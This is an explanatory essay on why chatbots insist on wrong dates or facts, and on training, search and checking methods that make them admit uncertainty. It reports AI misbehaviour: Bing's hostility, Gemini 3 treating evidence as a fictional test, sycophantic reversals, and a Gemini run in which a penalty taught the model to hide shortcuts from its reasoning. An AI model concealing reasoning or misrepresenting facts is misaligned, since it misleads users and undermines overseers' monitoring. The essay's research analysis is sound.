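The most detailed explanation came from the writer Gwern Branwen, in a comment on the same post in February 2023. Gwern argued that Bing ran on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced, that nobody had trained it with RLHF, and that Microsoft had only trained it further on example dialogues.

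The argument for this was partly about time. ChatGPT's success had surprised both companies, and Bing's chatbot followed less than three months later. Gwern thought this too short for Microsoft to build its own RLHF system, and thought OpenAI unlikely to hand over its expensive collection of human feedback. (Gwern conceded in a footnote that Microsoft's chief executive had seen the model in the summer of 2022, so the company may have had about six months.)

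The hypothesis could also explain why one mistake leads to more. During training, a model that learns from examples always predicts the next token from good text. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including mistakes it has had no practice recovering from. Each mistake takes it further from anything in its training, which makes the next one more likely. Zhang and colleagues suggest the same cause for snowballing. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for text it wrote itself, so it can learn to recover from its mistakes. Gwern thought this was why ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner after a strange turn, while Bing became steadily stranger.

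Gwern later added to the comment that events had confirmed the hypothesis, but they confirmed only half of it. Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi said that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, but his statement, quoted in GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4*, did not mention human feedback.

For the other half, the comment relies on indirect evidence:

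- Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for the model at Microsoft, described its training at some length at the launch and did not mention RLHF.
- Parakhin often corrected people's mistakes about Bing on Twitter but did not correct this claim.
- On 1 March, Parakhin wrote that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Gwern took this to mean that the earlier model had not had such training.
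- The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training.

Bird may have left RLHF out of a talk for a general audience, and Parakhin's silence proves little. The remark of 1 March shows that some of Bing's models had been through RLHF by then, which is compatible with either view of the model that ran on 12 February. OpenAI's reported warning is the best of the four, but it doesn't say what kind of training was missing. Gwern was also too confident on another point, calling the leaked instructions fake when Microsoft had already confirmed one version of them. (Gwern later softened this to the view that they were incomplete and partly invented.)

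The hypothesis is still plausible, especially because little or no RLHF would explain why Bing behaved differently from ChatGPT. But the difference could also have come from Bing's underlying model, its instructions or its search engine. Hubinger raised the more worrying possibility that this kind of hostile behaviour is harder to train out of more capable models.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

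On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, Andrej Karpathy had an argument with it much like the one about *Avatar*. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had early access to the model. He told it that the year was 2025, and it denied this.

*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a long review of the model, quotes the original report, which is Karpathy's post on X. Karpathy gave the model articles and images from 2025, and it "kept insisting it was all fake". It accused Karpathy of generating them with AI, and pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails of image search results as "dead giveaways". Karpathy then noticed that the model's Google Search tool was off. With the tool on, the model searched the web and changed its answer.

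According to a news story carried by BusinessGhana, the model then wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised for "gaslighting" Karpathy. The story attributes the mistake to training data that ended in 2024. Karpathy's post, unlike the story, mentions that the model may have been an earlier version with a "stale system prompt", which could also explain the mistake. If that prompt contained an old date, the model got the wrong year from a source it normally has good reason to trust. That would make its position more reasonable than Bing's, since Bing had stated the right date itself.

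Other users encountered the problem without a stale prompt. Alice Blair, who wrote *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, asked the finished model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The model's instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its chain of thought, the model treated that date as part of a fictional scenario and the newsletter as fiction, and it doubted that GPT-5 existed. Its reply gave ordinary editing suggestions and showed no sign of this reasoning.

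The problem lasted for months. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, a user describes asking the model about current events with search switched on. The model found accurate news, but its reasoning suggested that the news might be simulated. When the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, three years to the day after the *Avatar* conversation, the reasoning cited this as further evidence of a test. The final answers were nearly always reasonable and truthful, but it is doubtful whether they were honest, since the reasoning behind them treated the same facts as probably invented.

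Gemini 3 denied the date and explained away the evidence even though Google had put it through extensive post-training, which weakens the explanation from missing RLHF. Oriol Vinyals, one of Google's research leaders, gave improvements in post-training as one of two reasons for the model's success. Blair suspects that training caused the denial, because Google used so much reinforcement learning on test-like tasks that the model came to expect any situation to be artificial. This is a guess from outside the company, but if it is right, the cause was nearly the opposite of the one Gwern proposed for Bing.

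The hypothesis could still explain what was peculiar to Bing. Karpathy reported that Gemini 3 accused him of trickery, but he reported no scolding or demand for an apology, and Gemini 3 apologised once it had searched. RLHF may do more to keep a chatbot polite than to make it accept a correction. Both cases clearly involved training text that ended well before the conversation.

### Giving up a correct answer

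Many chatbots have the opposite fault. They apologise and change a correct answer when a user objects, even if the user only asks "Are you sure?" Researchers treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

The comments under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* include a dispute about where sycophancy comes from. In 2022, Anthropic measured how often models repeated a user's own opinion back to them. The largest model did so about 75% of the time before any reinforcement learning, compared with 50% by chance, and RLHF made little difference. One commenter tried to reproduce this with OpenAI's models but found that some of the post-trained models were sycophantic and none of the purely pretrained ones were. The commenter added that if OpenAI's pattern held for Bing, its lack of sycophancy would support Gwern's hypothesis. Gwern replied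 that Bing was in fact cooperative until someone started an argument.

The measurements conflict, and because they concern opinions, they are only indirect evidence of how readily a model gives up a fact. A model might agree with a user's politics and still stand by a date. Still, there is good reason to expect human approval to encourage models to give up facts, because a rater who can't check an answer, and has just told the model it is wrong, will probably prefer a reply that agrees.

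A chatbot can be both stubborn and sycophantic, and Gemini 3 has been described as both. The review that quotes Karpathy's argument with it also says it has "no spine" and describes its "willingness to glaze or reverse itself" ("glaze" is slang for flatter). A reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reported another kind of stubbornness. After they had corrected a document and pasted it in again, Gemini kept insisting that the old errors were there. Bing, too, quickly apologised for giving the correct date, then would not give up the false one.

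A developer therefore can't solve the problem by making a model more or less deferential. More deference would have helped Curious_Evolver, who was right, but it would also make the model give in to users who are wrong. One of the leaders of Google's post-training praised Gemini 3 for telling her "what I need to hear" instead of just cheering her on. That quality is useful when a model can tell that the user is mistaken, but it can lead a model that has the year wrong to keep contradicting a user who has it right.

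### What a good response to correction requires

Whether a model should change its answer depends on how much evidence the objection contains. In symbols, if $E$ is what the user has said or shown, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds, before the user objected, that the answer was correct. The second is the probability of the objection if the answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

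Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, which means odds of 9 to 1. The following figures are invented, but they show how much the kind of objection matters:

| What the user offers | How many times likelier if the answer is wrong | Model's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 1.5 | 86% |
| A flat contradiction, on a subject the user probably knows | 5 | 64% |
| A phone that shows a different year | 100 | 8% |

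People ask "Are you sure?" about right answers nearly as often as about wrong ones, so the question is only weak evidence of an error. A model that reverses its answer in response is giving in to the user. But phones almost never show the wrong year, so the same model should change its answer when the user reports the year on their phone. Bing instead suggested that the phone had a virus, which was possible but much less likely than Bing being wrong.

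Repeating a claim should count for little, whether the user or the chatbot does it. A user who says "you are wrong" for the third time has given almost no new reason to believe it. The model's earlier statements make it more likely to say the same thing again, but they are not new evidence either. Bing had no better grounds for saying it was 2022 in its sixth reply than in its first, and its statement "I'm Bing, and I know the date" did not provide any.

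The odds a model starts with also matter. Developers release a model only after months of training, and the public may use it for a year or more after that. A model whose training text ends in 2024 should therefore put high odds on the present being later, even before anyone tells it the date. Gemini 3 started with odds close to certainty that it was still 2024, so it could rate almost any other explanation of Karpathy's articles as more likely than the true one.

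Gemini 3 was right to give its own search more weight, because users can forge a screenshot more easily than the results of a search that the model runs itself. But the search confirmed headlines that Karpathy had already shown it and that it had dismissed as fakes. Forgery is a much less plausible explanation for a large set of unrelated articles and images that all agree on the year than for a single article, and people have little reason to go to such trouble over the date.

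Sometimes the model can't confirm the date. Without a search tool, Gemini 3 could have replied that its training text ended in 2024, that the articles suggested it was now 2025, and that it had no way to check. Bing could have told Curious_Evolver that if it was February 2023, the film had been out since December, and then looked for a cinema showing it.

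## Training models to admit ignorance

A chatbot is unlikely to answer that carefully unless its developers train it to. Training a model to write "I don't know" more often is easy, but it is much harder to get it to do so mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong, including questions on subjects the training didn't cover. Every such method also makes the model withhold some correct answers, so a fall in errors means little without a count of the correct answers lost.

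### Examples of "I don't know"

The oldest approach is to write example dialogues in which the assistant admits ignorance and train the model to imitate them. The questions are hard to choose. Training the model to say "I don't know" when it could have answered teaches it to withhold answers it could give, while training it to give correct answers to questions beyond its ability teaches it to state things it has no basis for. A large model may be able to answer questions that a small one can't, so no single set of examples suits both.

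Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, therefore based the labels on each model's own mistakes. They had the model answer every training question once and compared its answer with the reference. They then wrote out each question with the correct answer and added "I am sure" if the model was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. They trained the model on these texts in the ordinary way. In use, the model first answers, and a program then asks it whether it is sure.

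The researchers tested this on early Llama-type models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated the average precision, a score that is 100 if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one and roughly equal to the model's accuracy if the ranking is random. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary training on correct answers. On MMLU subjects left out of the training, it scored 77.4, compared with 67.4.

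Elsewhere the gains were small or absent. On ParaRel, another set of factual questions, the 13-billion model scored 94.4 on familiar topics, against 94.0 for its ordinary counterpart, and the 7-billion model did worse than its counterpart on unfamiliar ones (74.6 against 78.1). The smallest model scored about 25 on MMLU with either kind of training, the score expected from guessing among four options. Labelling from a single attempt may be part of the problem, because a model that guesses gets about a quarter of such questions right, and R-Tuning marks all of those "I am sure".

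A variant avoids this by asking each question ten times and marking as unsure the half of the questions whose answers vary most. It scored higher than the original on ParaRel for all three models, though not consistently on MMLU.

R-Tuning looked most impressive on questions with no answer, such as questions about invented concepts. The 13-billion-parameter model declined to answer 96% to 98% of them, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary training. But these tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

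Asaria and colleagues trained small models to abstain where their own confidence was lowest. After the training, Llama 3.1 8B gave about 38 fewer wrong answers and about 24 fewer correct ones per 100 questions, assuming it had attempted every question before.

### Rewards with three outcomes

Fixed training examples reflect what the model knew before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model tries questions during training and receives a reward for each attempt, so the training can adjust to what the model can currently do. A wrong answer and "I don't know" usually earn the same reward. The obvious fix is to use the scoring that discourages guessing on tests, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer.

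In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call this reinforced hesitation. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each with a different penalty, on the harder problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The table shows how the copies did on 2,538 test problems. The figures marked "about" were calculated from the published ones.

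| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

With a penalty of 1, the model gave one fewer correct answer and five fewer wrong ones per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 eliminated about 25 more correct answers but only three or four more wrong ones. That trade is still worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but few everyday questions carry that much risk.

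The method worked even better on logic puzzles in which each inhabitant of an island either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out who is who. Mohamadi and colleagues used an even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 80,000 training puzzles. Without a penalty, the model got about 84% right and hardly ever declined. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right, declined 19.5%, and gave wrong or garbled answers to the remaining 3% or so. Models trained with penalties learned to tell easy puzzles from hard ones, declining 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.

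However, a high penalty can ruin the training. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but only 10% by step 300. Training probably fails this way because it compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, and the model can't learn that answering might have earned a higher one.

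The same pattern of fewer errors and more refusals appeared when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on one set of medical exam questions and tested it on another. This is some evidence that the training transfers, but both sets cover medicine.

They also tried to recover withheld answers by giving each question to the most cautious model first and passing it to a bolder one if the first declined. On MATH, a chain ending with the penalty-1 model got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, nearly the same as the penalty-1 model alone, though the chain does give declined questions another chance to be answered.

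### One model for every penalty

Training a new model for each penalty is impractical for a chatbot that answers both trivia and medical questions. It would be better to state the penalty in the prompt, as in open rubrics, and train one model to adapt to it. Several teams have tried this, with poor results.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on MATH with penalties from 0 to 10, which were stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty equal to the average did slightly better.

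In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the same trouble at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Their prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a certain threshold, and they set the penalty for mistakes to match. The threshold barely affected the model's refusals, and the model declined too often even when the prompt said that mistakes carried no penalty.

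Moon used examples instead of rewards to train OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to follow stated thresholds. The model's decisions were inconsistent at thresholds absent from its training, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed the test Moon set in advance, mostly because it often broke the rule it had been trained on.

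Terven and colleagues give one reason why rewards may fail to teach a model to admit ignorance. In their scoring, a correct answer earns 1 minus the threshold, a wrong answer loses an amount equal to the threshold, and abstaining earns nothing. If every sampled reply to a question gives an answer, raising the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. Training depends only on differences between rewards, so the threshold has no effect unless the model abstains in some of the replies.

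### Rewarding abstention by how well it fits

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts both the reward for saying "I don't know" and the penalty for a wrong answer. A fixed reward is the same whether the question was hopeless or easy, and a fixed penalty is the same for a wild guess as for a confident falsehood.

For an answer, they take the average probability $c$ that the model gave to its own tokens as its confidence. The reward is then

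$$r=\begin{cases}1-\tfrac12(1-c)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\[2pt] -1-\tfrac12c^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns −1.41, and one with a confidence of 0.3 earns −1.05.

For an abstention, the reward depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. The program estimates the probability that the model, if it answers, is right less than half the time, and pays more for abstaining the higher this probability is. With four other attempts, the formula in the paper gives these rewards:

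| The model's four other attempts | Reward for "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| All wrong | +0.47 |
| Three wrong, one right | +0.31 |
| Two wrong, two right | 0 |
| All right | −0.47 |

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of questions: TriviaQA (quiz questions), Natural Questions (questions people had typed into Google) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one document). Each question came with five passages from Wikipedia. The paper reports accuracy on attempted questions and the share of replies that were either correct or abstentions, and CalibraRL has the highest average on both for each model. But a model can raise both figures by declining more. The next table gives the underlying shares, calculated from the published scores and averaged over the three sets. "Fixed rewards" is TruthRL, an earlier method that gives rewards of 1, 0 and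 −1.

| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | correctness only | 53.8% | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | fixed rewards | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | correctness only | 55.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | fixed rewards | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

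With CalibraRL, Qwen gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than with fixed rewards. Llama only became more cautious, giving six fewer correct answers and six fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Most of the benefit came from simply having a third outcome. Switching Llama from rewards for correctness alone to fixed rewards led to 26 fewer wrong answers and 12 fewer correct ones.

The adaptive reward for abstaining seems to have encouraged the needless refusals it was meant to discourage. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a constant reward of zero, Llama declined about 46% of the questions instead of 50% and got slightly more questions right. The same happened with Qwen, though the difference was smaller. Starting from a model that had already had R-Tuning-style training also made the results worse.

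The caution carried over unevenly to other question sets. On Natural Questions, a Llama model trained on that set gave 14.4 more correct than wrong answers per 100 questions, while one trained on TriviaQA gave 9.7 more. On HotpotQA, the TriviaQA-trained model gave 1.4 more wrong answers than correct ones per 100 questions, so by that measure it would have done better to decline them all. All three sets consist of short factual questions with passages from Wikipedia, so one would expect larger losses on less similar tasks.

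### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of training a model to decide whether to answer, a developer can train it to answer every time and say how sure it is. The user, or a program, then decides which answers to rely on. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this by taking the ordinary reward for correctness and subtracting the squared gap between confidence and outcome, the same quantity that the Brier score averages. If $q$ is the confidence the model states and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

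$$R=y-(q-y)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. With probability $p$ the squared gap is $(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $q^2$. The expected reward is therefore

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and it lowers the reward otherwise. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 when the stated confidence is 30% and −0.27 when it is 90%.

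An accurate report earns $p^2$ on average, which grows with $p$, so the model still gains by finding better answers. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns an average of 0.64. If the reward depended only on the squared gap, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, ran this risk.

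Not every measure of calibration works, either. If the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining replaces the squared gap, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average. A wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model would again do better to be wrong on purpose.

Wu and colleagues derived the same formula as Damani's reward by starting with a three-outcome reward, rescaling it, and averaging it over every possible threshold between 0 and 1. Training a model to state its confidence therefore trains it for all penalties at once, so it doesn't have to learn to read the penalty from the prompt.

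Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed some of the passages needed to answer them, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They then tested it on other questions of the same kind and on six unfamiliar datasets, which included trivia, school mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
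|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions while lowering accuracy by less than one point. It roughly halved the error on unfamiliar questions, to 0.21, which is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could give high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

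When they trained on mathematics instead, the error on other subjects was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the reward based only on correctness. But the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers on those subjects only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. Much of the improvement probably came from the model being less sure of everything. That makes its percentages more accurate on average but doesn't help the user know which answers to distrust.

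Asking the model to reflect helped little without the reward. When the researchers told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

### A test of transfer from mathematics to trivia

Wu and colleagues ran a harder test of whether the effects of training with the confidence reward carry over to other subjects. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on mathematics problems, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which leading models had also guessed too much.

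On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 after training for correctness only. GPT-5 scored 0.71, although it solved far more of the problems. The reward also did not lower the small model's accuracy, which was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% under the ordinary reward.

On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 after the training. The model answered only about 6% of the questions correctly, so the gain can't come from added knowledge, and Wu and colleagues call calibration a skill that a model can learn separately from facts. They are right that some of the training carried over to SimpleQA. They also describe the model's calibration error as on a par with those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is true of Gemini (0.46 against 0.45), but Grok's error is much lower (0.31).

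The trained model was still badly overconfident. A program that showed only the answers given with at least 50% confidence would have made the right decision, showing a correct answer or withholding a wrong one, on 54% of the questions. Since the model answered only about six questions in 100 correctly, the program must have shown wrong answers to at least 40 in 100. With the untrained model, it would have shown wrong answers to at least 80.

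Wu and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require the model to state a percentage. They read its confidence from the critic, a second network that one common training algorithm uses to predict the reward. This method had the best calibration on hard mathematics, with an error of 0.06, but on SimpleQA its error was much higher than that of stated confidence (0.67 against 0.46). A method that performs best on the subject it was trained on may be a poor choice for a general chatbot.

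The reward can also train a model to flag the doubtful parts of a longer answer. In another version, the model gave a confidence score for each step of its written solution, and the training used the lowest score as the model's confidence in the whole solution. Although the reward depended only on the final result, the step scores became better at separating correct steps from faulty ones, as judged by GPT-5, with AUROC rising from 0.62 to 0.79.

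When the harm from an error is known and constant, training with a direct penalty may still work better. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models on MATH with one trained by Damani's method, withholding that model's answers when its confidence fell below the appropriate threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors lost no points, but the models trained with a penalty scored higher when errors did lose points, especially when the penalty was high.

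### Deciding which answers to show

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate program to check its answers. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with learned abstention in October 2026, using Qwen3-14B and TriviaQA questions.

To teach the model to abstain, the researchers used reinforcement learning with three-outcome rewards. They tried four variants of the training and ran each three times. To test the alternative, they had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 questions, then trained a second copy, the selector, to estimate from the question and answer whether the answer was correct. The system showed an answer only if this estimate, after a correction for miscalibration, exceeded the threshold. As a simpler control, they asked the original model whether its answer was true, corrected its estimate in the same way, and used the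 result to filter answers.

The table shows results per 100 questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85% and calculated from the published shares. Natural Questions was not used in training.

| Method | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 45 | 34 | 15 | 42 |
| Learned abstention, best variant | 22 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
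| Filter on the original model's confidence | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Learned selector | 26 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

On TriviaQA, the selector clearly beat the filter, with about ten more correct answers and no more wrong ones. It also did better than the best variant of learned abstention, and the three selectors took under two hours to train, compared with nearly 24 for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs. But its caution reduced the number of correct answers per 100 questions from the untrained model's 45 to only 26.

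On Natural Questions, the selector showed fewer than ten answers per 100 questions, and more than four in ten of those answers were wrong. At the thresholds the researchers had set, declining every question would have scored better. The selector had been trained on TriviaQA to estimate how reliable an answer was, and its estimates were misleading on Natural Questions, even though a reader might well consider the two sets the same kind of task.

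Exact-match grading accounts for part of that poor result. Terven and colleagues had 150 replies checked with human review and found that 40 the grader had marked wrong were right. After these corrections, the selector still scored slightly lower on Natural Questions than declining every question would have, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

This comparison shows that a developer with little computing power can get more from a separate check than from retraining the model. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the wrong tool, because each run used only 504 questions and the results of the three runs varied too much to tell whether any of the variants helped. The separate check also has a limit, since it can only withhold answers and can't make the model itself write that it is unsure.

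### Rewarding a confession separately

The rewards described so far apply to the answer itself, where honesty competes with being helpful, complete and correct. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a method called confessions, which rewards honesty separately. After answering, the model writes a second text reporting whether it broke its instructions or took an unintended shortcut. OpenAI described the method as an early proof of concept.

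Boaz Barak and three other researchers at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), explain that the training rewards the confession only for honesty, and that nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. They compare it to an "anonymous tip line" on which a model can report itself and collect a reward while keeping any reward it got by misbehaving. The method depends on keeping the two rewards separate. If admitting to an invented fact lowered the reward for the answer, the training would favour models that invent facts without admitting it.

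Because training rewards the answer separately from the confession, the method does nothing to stop the model from making things up. It also blocks no correct answers until someone uses the confessions to decide which answers to withhold. The GPT-5 confession figures in the earlier discussion of lying allow a rough estimate of what would happen then. Per 100 answers, a program that withheld every answer with a confession would have stopped about 39 that contained a hallucination and missed about 3, but it would also have withheld 11 that contained none.

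### Penalising what a model admits

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run that accidentally penalized admissions. The run included a penalty for taking shortcuts, which also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

Shortcuts that the model openly discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught it, at least in part, not to mention shortcuts in its reasoning.

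These were shortcuts rather than invented facts, but a developer training against fabrication could easily make the same mistake. A reasoning model sometimes writes that it doesn't know something, or that a file is missing, and then answers as if it knew or had the file. Penalising such reasoning would probably remove the remark before the false answer, and the developer would lose the best evidence that the model had detected the problem. Google cites the result to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

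## Search, instructions and consistency checks

Most organisations that offer a chatbot can't retrain its model, because another company owns it. They can still connect the chatbot to a search engine, write its instructions, and run a program that checks its answers before users see them. Users can do a little of this themselves, for example by switching on search or asking the same question twice.

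### What search fixes

Search supplies facts that a model never learned because they are obscure or newer than its training text. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports a test of this on six commercial chatbots. Each day, researchers took that day's stories from six regional BBC news services and wrote questions about details such as exact figures, named sources and times. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, although none could have learned that day's news in training.

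These were multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell by 11 to 13% when the best systems had to answer in their own words. More than 70% of the errors in the audit came from failing to find the right source. Models that found it almost always extracted the right answer. All the models did worst on the Hindi questions, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other services. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

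Search can also help when false claims are circulating. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

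### What search leaves

A model with a search tool may not use it, because many questions don't seem to need a search. The consumer organisation Which? asked several chatbots how to calculate capital gains tax. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT referred a user who wanted to trace a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. A model can make such mistakes by answering from memory, or by searching and finding an old page.

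A chatbot can also find a good page and misreport it, as Bing did with Gap's accounts. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study, published in October 2025 by 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). This result is compatible with the Stanford scores because the Stanford questions each asked for one detail, whereas the broadcasters' journalists assessed whole answers. An answer can give the right figure and still present someone's opinion as fact.

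Sometimes the sources are the problem. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* found that chatbots relied on old forum threads and cited vague or nonexistent sources. There may not yet be a reliable page about a new rumour or a fake photograph.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models said that an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from NASA's Artemis II mission, was real. The two Gemini models still said so after the fact check appeared, but Full Fact does not list ChatGPT or Grok among those that repeated the mistake. Publishing a correction therefore seems to help some chatbots and not others. A chatbot can also make a new error after a correction. Grok first attributed an invented remark about the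 UK to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and later said that Mamdani was not the mayor.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to match PolitiFact's rating, choosing from six options. Web search helped inconsistently, but evidence selected in advance helped a great deal. This finding is more useful to an organisation with its own reliable documents, such as a tax office, than to someone asking a chatbot about a rumour, who mainly needs help finding the evidence.

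### Answers that change from one day to the next

In October 2026, Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a longer project. For ten weeks, Full Fact's fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading AI models every day. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. For the report, the team marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand against its own benchmark answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

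The team scored the answers for factuality, transparency about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which included balance. On many questions the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the sensitive subjects. The most common weaknesses were presenting outdated information as current and giving rules that apply in one part of the UK as though they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a model was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

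Full Fact was right to score consistency separately from factuality, because a chatbot that gave last year's benefit rate every day for ten weeks would be perfectly consistent but wrong. A change can also be an improvement. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists several reasons why a chatbot's answer changes: reliable reporting appears and the models begin to cite it, companies adjust their systems, and results vary with a user's location, subscription and earlier conversations. Answers also vary because models pick tokens with some randomness. A person who asks only on Sunday cannot tell that Monday's answer would be different.

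Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general. The daily repetition is valuable because about 70 answers to the same question can reveal inconsistency that asking once would not.

### Putting the date in the instructions

A program can prevent many date errors by inserting the current date into the instructions at the start of every conversation. The instructions should also give the date when the model's training text ends, so that the model can work out which period it knows little about. They should tell the model to look up anything that may have changed in that period, such as a price, the holder of an office or whether a film has come out, before stating it.

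The last instruction is the hardest to follow. A question like "How do I calculate capital gains tax?" contains no word such as "today" or "latest", so the model has to recognise that tax rates go out of date. A wrong date in the instructions may also be worse than none, and a correct one doesn't always work. Gemini 3 sometimes treated the date it was given as part of a fictional test.

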